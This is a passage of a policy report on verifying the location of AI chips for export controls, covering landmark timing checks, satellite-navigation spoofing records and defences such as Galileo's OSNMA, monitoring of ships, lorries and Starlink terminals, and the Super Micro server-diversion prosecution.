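### How many landmarks, and where

The landmarks a verifier needs depend mainly on the excess delay, meaning the measured round-trip time minus the time light would need to reach the chip and return in a straight line. With an excess of *e* milliseconds, the chip could be up to 150*e* kilometres farther from the landmark than it claims. A landmark can therefore clear a chip that is *x* kilometres from the nearest forbidden territory only if

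e < x/150

Extra landmarks don't relax this condition. They only improve the chance that one of them has a short, direct route to the chip.

For most of the places where smugglers buy chips, the condition is easy to meet. Kuala Lumpur is about 310 kilometres from Singapore. Kohls and Diaz put the slowest internet speeds at 22% of the speed of light, at which the round trip would take about 9 milliseconds. That would leave about 4 milliseconds for signing within the Singapore landmark's 13-millisecond limit. But at the slower pace of the 950-kilometre route that Abdou and colleagues measured, the round trip would take about 15 milliseconds and the chip would fail, so a second landmark in Kuala Lumpur would be sensible.

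One nearby landmark can show that a chip is where it should be, so the landmarks don't have to surround the chip, and none has to be in China. Systems that rely on more distant servers do need them on several sides. In VerLoc's simulations, 95% of the failed checks on servers in Spain, at the corner of Europe, involved reference servers that were all in one direction. In Romania, which is more central, about 20% did.

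This explains why estimates of the number of landmarks differ so much. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats an early IAPS figure of "several dozen", while later cost estimates assume 100 to 500. BFT-PoLoc used 450 servers to locate machines precisely over a large area. To show only that chips are not in China, a verifier could put three landmarks in each major data-centre hub and require two to clear each chip. A single faulty or dishonest landmark then could not clear a smuggled chip or block a legitimate one. Covering forty hubs this way would take 120 landmarks.

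The landmarks' network connections matter as much as their positions. IAPS's outline recommends hosting landmarks in data centres that connect directly to the chip owners' internet providers, because a cloud company's private network can add delay. This is a drawback of renting landmarks from large cloud companies, as the H100 prototype did. In countries with less developed networks, even domestic traffic may travel through a foreign city. Chip owners would also have to let the landmarks' messages through their firewalls.

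Sites near a forbidden border need more precise location checks. IAPS's outline calls for particularly dense landmark coverage in Taiwan and South Korea. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* says that a landmark very close to a chip can measure its position precisely, and that the landmark could itself be a secured device. A landmark inside the data centre would remove nearly all the network delay, but the verifier would have to be sure that nobody had moved the landmark. The chip would also have to reply very quickly, for example with the short fingerprint that Kohls and Diaz propose. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding authenticated satellite signals at sites near a forbidden border.

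The published tests provide little evidence about the regions that matter most for smuggling. Abdou and colleagues ran their tests in North America, and Kohls and Diaz ran theirs in Europe. O'Gara and colleagues list the accuracy achievable in and around countries under export controls as an open question. A trial with honest chips in Malaysia, Thailand and Taiwan could answer much of that question.

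### Replies that arrive faster than expected

Limits based on typical internet delays are tighter, but they can fail if the holder has a faster line. IAPS's outline proposes a curve that gives a maximum distance for each delay, set so that about 95% of the observed connections fall below it. For the other 5%, the true distance is greater than the curve's maximum.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense landmarks near high-risk countries and a registry of where each chip should be. O'Gara and colleagues propose taking many measurements from many landmarks, so that a chip's holder would have to fake consistent times for all of them. IAPS's outline adds checks on the route the messages took. These measures all make deception harder, but the result is still an estimate based on typical connections rather than a guaranteed limit.

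The safest solution is for a verifier to clear chips using only the limit set by the speed of light in a vacuum, and to use the curve to notice suspicious changes in a chip's delay. In Singapore, honest chips can easily pass this stricter test because they have 13 milliseconds to reply. Near a border, honest chips may fail it, but a verifier who relaxes the test for them gives dishonest holders the same slack.

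### Landmarks that report false times

A holder can't make a chip's reply arrive before light could have carried it, but a compromised landmark can falsely report that it did. An attacker might take over the landmark's software or interfere with its clock. A wrong record of the landmark's position would do similar damage. Alpay and Alpay found one such error, which they took to be innocent. One of their 169 measuring devices reported a round trip of less than a millisecond, though its registered position was too far away for that to be physically possible. They discarded the reading because it contradicted the others.

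Sheng and colleagues built a similar precaution into BFT-PoLoc. The verifier decides in advance what share of the landmarks might be dishonest and, in every direction, ignores that share of the limits, starting with the tightest. With 20 landmarks and an assumed 10% dishonest, it would ignore the two tightest limits. This protects against false short times but makes the location estimate less precise, since the tightest limit usually comes from the nearest honest landmark. Where landmarks are sparse, the remaining limits could be too wide to be useful.

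BFT-PoLoc's guarantee assumes that dishonest landmarks are scattered at random. VerLoc also placed malicious servers at random in its simulations, and it leaves attackers who choose their positions strategically to future work. A state would concentrate its efforts on the few landmarks near where its chips were supposed to be, so a network could have 95% honest landmarks worldwide and still fail in one city.

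The three landmarks in a hub should therefore have different operators, buildings and network providers. IAPS's outline suggests running the landmarks' software in protected hardware that can attest that the software hasn't been altered. O'Gara and colleagues call for strong physical security and repeated measurements, which also help if somebody floods the landmarks with traffic to knock them offline. If a verifier doesn't trust the authorities in the country where the chips are, it can require confirmation from a landmark in a neighbouring country. A landmark in Singapore could provide this for much of Malaysia, but Taiwan and South Korea have no neighbour close enough.

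## Satellite navigation spoofing by states, and which defences held

Satellite navigation could cover places such as Seoul and Taiwan, where timing is too coarse, because a receiver with a clear view of the sky can find its position to within a few metres. But governments have been interfering with these receivers for years, causing thousands of ships and aircraft to report false positions. Their records show what forged signals can do and which defences held.

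### How a receiver works out its position

Each satellite carries an atomic clock and broadcasts a radio signal containing a navigation message and a ranging code. The message describes the satellite's orbit and the state of its clock. The code is a known pattern that the receiver lines up with its own copy to find out when the signal arrived.

Suppose satellite *i* is at position sᵢ when it sends a signal at time tᵢ, and the receiver's clock reads rᵢ when the signal arrives. If the receiver is at position x and its clock is fast by b, then

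c(rᵢ − tᵢ) = |x − sᵢ| + cb

where c is the speed of light. The receiver gets sᵢ and tᵢ from the satellite's signal and measures rᵢ itself. The unknowns are b and the three coordinates of x, so it needs at least four satellites. It has to solve for b because a clock error of one microsecond would change every measured distance by 300 metres.

The designers of the open civil signals published the codes and message formats so that any company could build a receiver, but forgers can use the same documents to imitate the signals. The satellites are about 20,000 kilometres up, and only around 10⁻¹⁶ watts reaches a receiver, so a small transmitter nearby can easily overpower the real signals.

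A satellite navigation receiver sends nothing to the satellites, so it can't issue a fresh challenge or time a round trip, as a landmark server can. It also lacks the ping check's protection against added delay, because delaying one satellite's signal makes only that satellite seem farther away, which can shift the calculated position in almost any direction.

### Jamming, spoofing and rebroadcast

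Jamming drowns out satellite signals with noise, so the receiver loses its position and the user usually notices. Spoofing imitates those signals, so the receiver keeps working but calculates the wrong position.

*Above Us Only Stars* (2019), the non-profit C4ADS's study of Russian interference, divides spoofing into two kinds. In denial-of-service spoofing, the false position is usually absurd enough for the user to notice, as when a ship at sea appears to be on a runway. In deception spoofing, the false position is plausible and the user acts on it. A smuggler would need deception spoofing, but the public record of state spoofing consists almost entirely of the denial-of-service kind, partly because victims of a successful deception don't know they have anything to report.

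A rebroadcast attack, or meaconing, doesn't require anyone to forge a signal. Someone receives the genuine signals with an antenna in one place and passes them to a receiver in another. Suppose the antenna is at position a, and the signals take an extra time D to get from there to the receiver. Every satellite's signal is late by the same amount, so the equation becomes

c(rᵢ − tᵢ) = |a − sᵢ| + c(b + D)

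The solution is x = a, with a clock error of b + D. The receiver reports the antenna's position instead of its own and treats the delay as clock error. The same effect occurs harmlessly when aircraft mechanics bring satellite signals into a hangar from a roof antenna, and every receiver in the hangar reports the antenna's position.

### From a captured drone to the circles of Shanghai

The first famous case may not have involved spoofing. In December 2011 Iran displayed an American RQ-170 surveillance drone that looked largely intact. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that Iran had cut the drone's communications and used false GPS signals to make it land. American officials blamed a malfunction, and neither government has published evidence that would settle the question. The engineer's account also doesn't explain how Iran got around the encrypted signals that American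 military receivers normally use.

In a controlled experiment in 2013, according to C4ADS, researchers from the University of Texas at Austin took over the GPS navigation of an $80 million superyacht with a $2,000 device the size of a small briefcase. The ship appeared on its instruments to be drifting off course, so the captain made small corrections, which took it several degrees off its true course. None of the navigation alarms went off.

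In June 2017 the instruments on a merchant ship, the *Atria*, showed it in the middle of Gelendzhik Airport, about 20 kilometres away on Russia's Black Sea coast. More than two dozen other ships reported similar problems that day. The US Maritime Administration then issued one of its first warnings about GPS interference.

C4ADS showed that the problem had started more than a year earlier. To avoid collisions, large ships broadcast their GPS positions over a radio system called AIS (Automatic Identification System). C4ADS searched these broadcasts for ships that appeared to be at airports. It found 9,883 suspected instances of spoofing, affecting 1,311 ships, between February 2016 and November 2018. In 7,910 of these, the ship was outside Russian territorial waters. Earlier public reports had counted fewer than 450 affected ships.

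The spoofers may have chosen airport positions to stop drones. Many commercial drones have built-in software that stops them flying near airports, so a drone that picks up a false airport position will land or turn back. C4ADS also found that brief spoofing episodes in remote places such as Arkhangelsk and Vladivostok coincided with visits by President Vladimir Putin. Russian-flagged ships were among the most affected, which suggests that the spoofers weren't targeting foreign shipping.

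The evidence for Russian responsibility is strong but mostly circumstantial. Axios' *How Russia tampers with GPS* (2019) noted that C4ADS did not formally accuse the Russian government. The best evidence concerns Syria, where C4ADS and the University of Texas used a receiver on the International Space Station to measure the interfering signal itself and trace it to Khmeimim, an airbase that Russian forces use. Near the transmitter, the false signals would have been 500 times stronger than the real ones.

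Nobody has established who caused the GPS anomalies in the port of Shanghai. In July 2019 the crew of an American container ship, the *Manukai*, saw another ship jump around on their display, and then their own ship's GPS failed. MIT Technology Review reported that November that C4ADS had found nearly 300 ships in the area reporting false positions on a single day in July. Many of these positions formed rings on land, known as "crop circles". Suspects included smugglers of oil and sand as well as the Chinese state. Smugglers were plausible because spoofing no longer required a government's resources. The parts for a home-made device cost C4ADS's researcher less than $350.

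### Ships since 2023

*She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) is the widest survey of spoofing at sea. It covers AIS broadcasts from more than 367,000 ships between late November 2024 and early February 2025. The team's software flagged ships that seemed to exceed 60 knots, cross land, or jump more than 5 kilometres from their expected course, then searched for places where many ships were flagged at once.

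At least 22 of the 31 persistent hotspots identified showed strong evidence of spoofing. The hotspots included the Black Sea, the eastern Mediterranean, the Baltic, the Strait of Hormuz and several Chinese rivers. A typical hotspot affected ships from 30 flag states, so the crews were probably not coordinating a deception. The true amount of spoofing is probably higher, because the method misses small displacements, episodes shorter than half an hour and interference with a single ship.

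One hotspot was in the Red Sea near Sudan, where the 75,000-ton container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in May 2025 and was stuck for more than five weeks. Raymaker and colleagues found the same pattern of false positions there in January, so a warning would have been possible months before the grounding.

The maritime data company Windward counted about 970 affected ships a day in the Gulf during the fighting of June 2025 (*Middle East on the Precipice*). By early February 2026, crews were again reporting more interference in the Strait of Hormuz, according to a warning to shipping from the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026). War between Iran, the United States and Israel began at the end of that month. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* reported a new Windward count of more than 1,100 affected ships in a single day.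 Some of them appeared to be at airports, inland in Iran, or on top of a nuclear power plant.

On 10 March JMIC (2026) reported more than 600 disruption events in the previous 24 hours. This doesn't necessarily mean the interference had eased, because JMIC counted events while Windward counted ships, and far fewer ships were passing through the strait by then. Thousands of vessels had trouble over the first two weeks of the war, according to Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens*.

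UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* suggests that both sides were responsible for the interference, not only Iran. Todd Humphreys, who leads the laboratory, thinks the Gulf states may have been disrupting signals along their own coasts to divert Iranian-designed drones. Ship data can't settle who was responsible. Raymaker and colleagues explain that AIS shows the position a receiver calculated but not the signal it received, so it can't identify the transmitter or its owner.

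### Aircraft since 2023

The newest figures for aviation come from the International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents more than 370 airlines. Reports of jamming were 67% higher in 2025 than in 2023, and reports of GPS spoofing were 193% higher, or nearly triple (IATA, 2026). Some of that increase could come from crews reporting more diligently. But later in 2026, IATA's head of operations, Careen, used IATA's flight data to report in *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world* that events in which aircraft lost the GPS signal had risen by a similar 60% since 2023.

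EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* cites a regional safety report from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, which counted 25,756 reports of jamming and 10,497 of spoofing between January 2023 and September 2024. A workgroup on GPS spoofing estimated that about 41,000 flights encountered spoofing in one month of summer 2024. The two counts cover different regions and use different methods, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most spoofing is missing from official statistics.

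Most of the recent reports from around the Baltic are of jamming. BNN.LV's *GPS signāla traucējumi Latvijas gaisa telpā saglabājas augstā līmenī* (2026) reported hundreds of disruptions in Latvian airspace as of June. In *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026), the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation, which campaigns for backups to GPS, attributes interference with Dutch aviation on 9 November to a probable Russian ship.

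Northern Europe had two large waves of GPS jamming in November, according to *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026). On 22 November, more than a tenth of the aircraft in parts of the Baltic region had trouble with GPS. A Danish naval officer mainly blamed Russia for the interference over Stockholm, while an analyst thought it came from a ship in the Baltic that had turned off its tracker. Both explanations could be true, but neither has been proven.

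### Encrypted military signals

Military receivers use ranging codes that change according to a secret key, so a forger without the key can't produce the right code. C4ADS notes that civilian receivers are more vulnerable than encrypted military ones. The best-known claim that anyone has spoofed an American military receiver is still Iran's from 2011, and nobody has confirmed it.

Encryption does much less against noise. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told a congressional committee in 2024 that the effectiveness of a precision artillery shell used in Ukraine had fallen from about 70% to 6% after six weeks of Russian countermeasures. Encryption also depends on people managing the keys properly. C4ADS lists military receivers as open to spoofing if their users forgot to load the current key.

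Encrypted signals would be a poor fit for export controls even if they were impossible to forge. Every receiver needs the secret key, and anyone who has the key can generate the signal as well as read it, so no government would want to put such keys in equipment it sells to customers it doesn't fully trust. An attacker can also fool a receiver by rebroadcasting encrypted signals, which doesn't require being able to read them.

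### What OSNMA authenticates

Galileo, the European Union's satellite system, has a defence that anyone can use, called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). It lets a receiver confirm that the navigation message came from Galileo and is unaltered. The EU's space agency, EUSPA, began public tests in November 2021 and declared the service operational on 24 July 2025, according to its *From Testing to Operations*.

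The obvious method would be to put a digital signature on every message, but the signal has too little room. OSNMA gets 600 bits every 30 seconds, and a single signature of a common type takes 512. It therefore uses shorter codes called tags. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) describes the checks, which work as follows:

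1. The receiver obtains Galileo's public key, either from the service's website or from the satellites.
2. Galileo prepares a long chain of secret keys. It computes each key from the next one with a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but impractical to reverse. The satellites broadcast the first key in the chain, called the root key, with a digital signature that the receiver checks against the public key.
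3. A satellite broadcasts its navigation message with a tag. Galileo computes the tag from the message and a key in the chain that it has not yet released.
4. The satellites later broadcast that key. The receiver applies the one-way function to it repeatedly until it reaches the root key, which proves that the new key belongs to the chain.
5. The receiver uses the new key to compute the tag for itself. If the result matches the tag it received earlier, the message is genuine.

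Once Galileo has released a key, anyone can use it to make a valid tag, so the receiver must be sure that the message and tag arrived before the key was public. This requires an independent clock accurate to within tens of seconds. The receiver must also check at least 40 bits of tag for each set of data, so a forger who guesses has about a one in 1.1 trillion chance of success.

OSNMA stops a forger who makes up navigation messages. It also stops one who replays yesterday's recording, if the receiver has the correct date. This is a real improvement because many simple spoofing tools generate their messages in advance.

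### Why genuine data doesn't prove a genuine position

A receiver calculates its position from where the satellites were and when their signals arrived. OSNMA authenticates the data used to calculate the satellites' positions (sᵢ) and the clock information behind tᵢ, but it doesn't protect the arrival times (rᵢ). The navigation message describes the satellites, so a given satellite's message is the same in Singapore and Shenzhen, and having a genuine copy doesn't show where the receiver is.

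In a rebroadcast, the receiver gets the real message, tag and key in the right order. Everything arrives late by D, but OSNMA's clock check allows for tens of seconds, and the signal would need only about 13 milliseconds to travel from Singapore to Shenzhen by straight fibre. All five steps would succeed, and the receiver would calculate the position of an antenna in Singapore.

The European Union's service definition for OSNMA states that OSNMA authenticates data but not ranging, and that it doesn't by itself guarantee an authentic position. EUSPA's *Galileo to be the first GNSS to offer authentication service worldwide* acknowledges that OSNMA doesn't prevent spoofing or jamming, though it makes spoofing much harder.

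Galileo plans two more public services that would authenticate the ranging code as well. It also has an encrypted service for governments.

| Galileo service | Open to | Authenticates data | Authenticates ranging | Works in real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSNMA | Public | Yes | No | No |
| Open Service Authentication (planned) | Public | Yes | Yes | No |
| Signal Authentication Service (planned) | Public | Yes | Yes | No |
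| Public Regulated Service | Governments | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Authenticated ranging would stop a forger from combining genuine data with an invented ranging code, but it wouldn't stop a rebroadcast, because the ranging code in a rebroadcast is genuine too. The European Union rates all three public services as good enough for consumers and businesses but below governmental standards and needs.

GPS is further behind than Galileo in authenticating its signals. A US advisory board recommended a service similar to OSNMA for receivers that can connect to the internet, and a white paper set out the idea in May 2023. RNTF's *Galileo OSNMA Initial Service is now Operational!* (2025) reports that it was still a proposal when Galileo's service began. A more ambitious American scheme, Chimera, would authenticate the ranging code as well as the data, and an experimental satellite launched in August 2025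 carries equipment to test it. Galileo may authenticate GPS navigation data before GPS does, since EUSPA's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) describes plans for Galileo to broadcast that authentication.

OSNMA has rarely been tested in real attacks because few of the targeted receivers can use it. The EU already requires it in new tachographs, which record lorry drivers' hours. In aviation, where spoofing does the most harm, standards bodies are only now adding it to receiver requirements, according to EUSPA's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication adds another layer of protection*. Relay protection for payment cards was similarly slow to reach shops.

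### Antennas that detect direction

Satellites are spread across the sky, but a spoofer usually sends all its false signals from one place, often near the horizon. An array of several small antennas can measure each signal's direction and reject those from the wrong direction. This works against rebroadcast signals as well as forged ones, because it doesn't depend on what the signals contain.

Raymaker and colleagues list this method among defences that researchers have tested in controlled settings. It has faced a harsher test in the war in Ukraine, where Russia fits antenna arrays to its attack drones and glide bombs, and has added more antennas to each array as Ukrainian interference improved. The arrays must have helped, or Russia would have stopped paying for them, but the smaller ones evidently weren't enough.

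An antenna array also works only if the attacker is outside the drone and some distance away. It protects against a transmitter on the ground, but not against someone who could take the drone apart and feed a different signal into the receiver, bypassing the antennas.

### Other instruments and clocks

The defence with the best record is to check the satellite position against another source. Airliners carry inertial sensors, which track movement by measuring acceleration and rotation, and can also use radio beacons on the ground. Careen says that losing GPS makes a crew's work harder but that the aircraft can still navigate safely, and urges governments to keep the beacons. Katola describes a case in Finland, where interference disrupted a Finnair flight's approach to Kuopio. The crew climbed away, approached from another direction and still landed on time.

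Ships have simpler alternatives. During the Gulf crisis, JMIC advised crews to check their GPS position against radar and visible landmarks. An independent measurement of the ship's course would have given the captain of the yacht in the 2013 experiment a better chance of noticing the deception.

These checks fail when the second instrument also relies on GPS. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory notes that ships use GPS to set their clocks and regulate their radar. Its *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) explains that a ship with a false position broadcasts it over AIS, so the false position also appears on other ships' displays. Aircraft have similar problems, and the ICAO report cited by EconoTimes lists terrain warnings among the systems that interference can degrade.

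Manufacturers are still collecting data on how satellite navigation interference affects aircraft. *Boeing’s Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring software that records each symptom of interference and the aircraft's location at the time. Boeing uses these records in a three-phase plan to reduce the effects on its aircraft.

Inertial sensors can't replace satellites for long, because small errors accumulate. A constant error of *e* in the measured acceleration becomes a position error of about

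½et²

after a time *t*. An error of 0.01 metres per second squared, a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, puts the position out by 1.8 kilometres after ten minutes. Good aircraft systems are far more accurate than this, but they too need correcting on a long flight.

A clock is a more direct defence against rebroadcast, because the attack makes the receiver's clock appear wrong by an extra D. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, a signal needs almost 9 milliseconds to travel from Singapore to Shenzhen. A receiver whose clock was already accurate to within a few milliseconds would detect the delay. But an ordinary quartz clock with an error of one part in a million drifts by 86 milliseconds a day, so it would stay accurate enough for only about two and a half hours. A small atomic clock could last much longer if it had power for the whole journey from the factory.

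### Why satellite positioning suits data-centre chips poorly

Satellite signals barely reach the inside of a data centre, so a practical system would need a roof antenna with a cable running down to the receiver. Many data centres already have this arrangement to keep their clocks accurate. But the receiver calculates the position of the antenna, and the holder decides where the antenna goes and what the receiver's cable is connected to.

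A data centre's location is easier to fake than a ship's was in the cases at sea. The spoofers in the Black Sea had to overpower real satellite signals across many kilometres and mislead moving ships whose crews could check their position by sight. A data centre doesn't move, so its false position can stay the same for years. Its operator can also feed false signals into the antenna cable without transmitting anything through the air. C4ADS and Raymaker and colleagues detected spoofing because it affected many bystanders at once, but spoofing through a cable would affect none.

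The defences that protect ships and aircraft don't transfer well to location attestation for servers. OSNMA, Galileo's signal authentication service, would accept genuine signals relayed from an antenna in another country. An antenna array doesn't help if the server's holder can bypass it. A motion sensor can't distinguish a stationary server in Singapore from one in Shenzhen, and it would miss the journey between them unless it had power throughout. Pilots and ships' crews compare their instruments because they want to know where they are, but a smuggler would ignore any discrepancy.

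A trusted clock would help, but it would also make the satellites less necessary. Unless the chip has its own atomic clock, the verifier has to give it the time over a network that the holder controls. To be sure the time didn't arrive late, the verifier would have to time an authenticated exchange with the chip, which amounts to a ping check.

Satellite positioning could also raise false alarms about honest chip holders. Data centres in the Gulf states are major buyers of AI chips, and interference in March 2026 made ships nearby appear to be inland in Iran. A data centre in Abu Dhabi could likewise appear to be in the wrong place. Inside GNSS warns that automated compliance systems may treat false ship tracks as evidence of port visits that never took place. A chip lock that relied on satellite positions could shut down a whole data centre because of interference from someone else's air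 defences.

The field record is therefore consistent with CSET's finding that satellite positioning fails on security. Satellite positioning can still be a cheap additional check on holders who have little reason to cheat, such as a large cloud company that might lose track of a shipment. OSNMA would improve that check at almost no cost to the verifier.

At a data centre near a forbidden border, satellite positioning could help show that nobody had moved a landmark server installed there. The verifier would have to seal the server, an antenna array, a receiver and an atomic clock in a single unit on the roof, and inspect it regularly.

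## What happens when the holder of the device is the one who lies

When the holder of a diverted chip wants to hide its location, the verifier has to detect the false result without help from anyone at the site. Most victims of car-key relays and navigation spoofing, by contrast, want an accurate result and will report a false one.

Regulators already face this problem with oil tankers, fishing boats, lorries and satellite internet terminals, where the monitored party holds the device and may have a reason to mislead. A plausible hypothesis is that regulators catch such lies mainly through sources the holder doesn't control, such as satellite images, network records or random physical checks.

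### Tankers that broadcast false positions

The main treaty on safety at sea requires ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages to carry AIS, the radio system that broadcasts a ship's position. They must keep it on unless the captain thinks broadcasting would endanger the ship. Every crew wants to avoid collisions, so the system's designers had little reason to expect lies. AIS broadcasts carry no digital signature.

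Governments and insurers later began using the same broadcasts to enforce oil sanctions, which gave some crews a reason to falsify them. In 2022 the New York Times reported that Windward had found more than 500 cases of ships manipulating their satellite navigation to hide where they were. This counts only detected cases, so the true number is probably higher.

Satellite images exposed some of the best-documented lies about location. In 2023 the New York Times described a tanker, the *Cathay Phoenix*, whose broadcasts placed it in the sea west of Japan while satellite images showed it at Kozmino, a Russian oil port. The crew controlled the transmitter but couldn't hide the ship from satellites. A GPU inside a building isn't visible in satellite images, and data centres look much alike from above.

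The authorities responded by making lying riskier, and did not change the transmitter. In May 2020 the United States told insurers, banks and shipping registries to treat AIS manipulation as a warning sign of sanctions evasion. In December 2023 the assembly of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, called for closer inspection of ships that hide their positions or identities. By the end of 2025 the European Union had also barred from its ports more than 500 ships in Russia's "shadow fleet", whether or not they had lied about their positions. Many of these ships kept trading with buyers who didn't mind. Exposure therefore worked best against owners who still needed Western insurers and ports.

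### Fishing boats that go silent

Fishing authorities wanted a device that was harder to tamper with. The EU requires boats at least 12 metres long to carry a sealed satellite unit that reports their position to the authorities, normally at least every two hours. If the unit fails, the captain must send positions by other means every four hours, and the boat may not leave port again until the unit is repaired. This lets an honest crew finish its trip but prevents a dishonest one from using a broken unit to avoid automatic tracking indefinitely.

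The best public figures on evasion come from AIS, which many larger fishing boats also carry. Welch and colleagues (*Science Advances*, 2022) found more than 55,000 occasions between 2017 and 2019 when fishing vessels seemed to have switched it off deliberately. These gaps hid up to 6% of the fleet's activity and were concentrated in places with a reputation for illegal fishing, such as the edge of Argentina's waters. Some crews had other motives, such as hiding a good fishing ground from competitors or their position from pirates.

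Paolo and colleagues used radar satellites, which can detect ships at night and through cloud, and reported in *Nature* in 2024 that about three quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels didn't appear in public tracking data. Most of these absences aren't evidence of lying, because many of the boats weren't required to use AIS, and some may have been reporting privately to their own governments. A regulator can treat a missing signal as a warning only if it knows which boats should be transmitting. The same is true of chips, and this is the strongest reason for a registry.

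The EU's 2023 revision of its fishing rules extends tracking to smaller boats over several years. It also requires cameras on some larger boats that regulators consider likely to break the rules on discarding fish. The cameras add a second source of evidence, but they too are aboard the holder's boat.

### Lorries with a sealed recorder

The tachograph is the closest of these devices to a tamper-resistant chip. EU law generally limits lorry drivers to nine hours of driving a day and requires a 45-minute break after four and a half hours. A sealed recorder in the cab logs the hours, and an approved workshop inspects it every two years. The driver and the haulier can both gain from a false record, and they have the recorder to themselves most of the time between inspections.

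Some lorry drivers interfered with their tachograph's motion sensor so that a lorry on the motorway appeared to be parked. Others drove using a colleague's card. Police regularly find manipulated tachographs, but these finds are a poor measure of how common manipulation is, because officers tend to stop lorries they already suspect.

From 2012, the EU required new recorders to compare the sensor's signal with a second, independent source of motion data. The first "smart" tachograph, compulsory in new lorries from June 2019, added satellite positions at the start and end of the working day and after every three hours of driving. The second version, required in new lorries from August 2023, also records border crossings and uses Galileo's signal authentication, although some early units went on sale before that service was ready.

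All of these cross-checks take place inside the lorry, where the haulier can tamper with every part. They make cheating harder because the false readings have to agree with one another. The smart tachograph also lets police at the roadside read warning data from a passing lorry by short-range radio, including signs of attempted tampering or of conflict between the sensors. The law forbids automatic fines based on these data, so police mainly use them to decide which lorries to stop. CSET recommends the same combination of an alarm and a follow-up physical inspection for chips.

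### Starlink terminals on the wrong side of the front

SpaceX doesn't sell its Starlink satellite internet service in Russia, but Russian units obtained terminals through other countries and used them in occupied parts of Ukraine. Ukrainian military intelligence said in February 2024 that this use was becoming systematic. Elon Musk replied that, as far as SpaceX knew, it had sold no terminals to Russia directly or indirectly. Both statements could be true, since the terminals passed through resellers.

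Starlink, unlike a chipmaker, could tell roughly where every active terminal was, because its satellites have to aim a beam at each customer. But the Ukrainian army depended on the service in the same areas where Russian forces were using it. A terminal a few kilometres from the front could belong to either side, and even its true position didn't show which. The evidence of Russian use came mostly from outside the network, from intercepted conversations, captured terminals and the wreckage of drones.

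In May 2024 a Pentagon official said that the United States had worked with Ukraine and SpaceX to counter Russian use of the terminals, but that use continued. Early in 2026, after Ukraine found more terminals on Russian attack drones, SpaceX restricted fast-moving terminals. Ukraine and SpaceX then introduced a list of approved terminals, and unregistered ones lost service. Ukrainian officials and Russian military bloggers described widespread loss of connections on the Russian side. Ukrainian officials soon warned that Russians were trying to get Ukrainians, including the families of prisoners of war, to register terminals for them.

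The list succeeded in blocking terminals because they are useless without SpaceX's satellites. A diverted GPU can keep calculating without Nvidia, unless the chipmaker has built in an operating licence. The attempts to recruit Ukrainians also suggest that when such a block works, the people it shuts out turn to those who can vouch for a device.

### The replica servers in the Super Micro case

The case closest to a diverted chip involves no tracking device. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men linked to Super Micro Computer, a California maker of AI servers. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who worked in the company's Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker prosecutors call a "fixer".

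According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to Taiwan. From there they went to the Southeast Asian company, which allegedly had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth, about a fifth of that total, allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

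*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, describes how the company's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits as orders increased. Liaw and Chang allegedly tried to get the holds lifted. Prosecutors also accuse Chang of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it seem the buyer had enough data-centre space for everything it had bought.

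The servers were a harder problem, because auditors would expect to see them. Prosecutors allege that the defendants set out thousands of non-working replicas where the buyer was supposedly storing the real machines, including at a warehouse that the manufacturer audited in August 2025. One auditor apparently didn't look at them in person. KION, a Californian news outlet, reports the indictment's claim that Sun sent the auditor photos and videos of the replicas while the auditor was "off-site enjoying entertainment" at the buyer's expense.

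In December 2025 the Commerce Department did its own inspection, and some of the same replicas were allegedly brought out again. Sun and another broker are accused of moving labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes beforehand. Sun also made false statements to the Commerce officer during the inspection, according to the indictment as reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Avellar and Grunewald add that one of the defendants posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

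Surveillance cameras filmed the two brokers preparing the replicas. The Justice Department published stills in March but didn't explain whose cameras they were, when investigators obtained the recordings, or what first made them suspicious. The public account therefore doesn't show whether the inspection uncovered the fraud or investigators already knew about it.

### Where the case stands

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiring to violate export controls and obstructing justice. He is due to be sentenced in September 2027. As of October 2026, Liaw had pleaded not guilty and left the board, and Chang had not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip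 Case*).

On 8 December, the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against a further defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, for conspiring with Liaw and Chang. It describes the diversion as partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Megaspeed is a cloud computing company based in Singapore, and Shao allegedly helped finance its purchases, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's Huang Said 'Diversion Is Not Acceptable.'* (2026).

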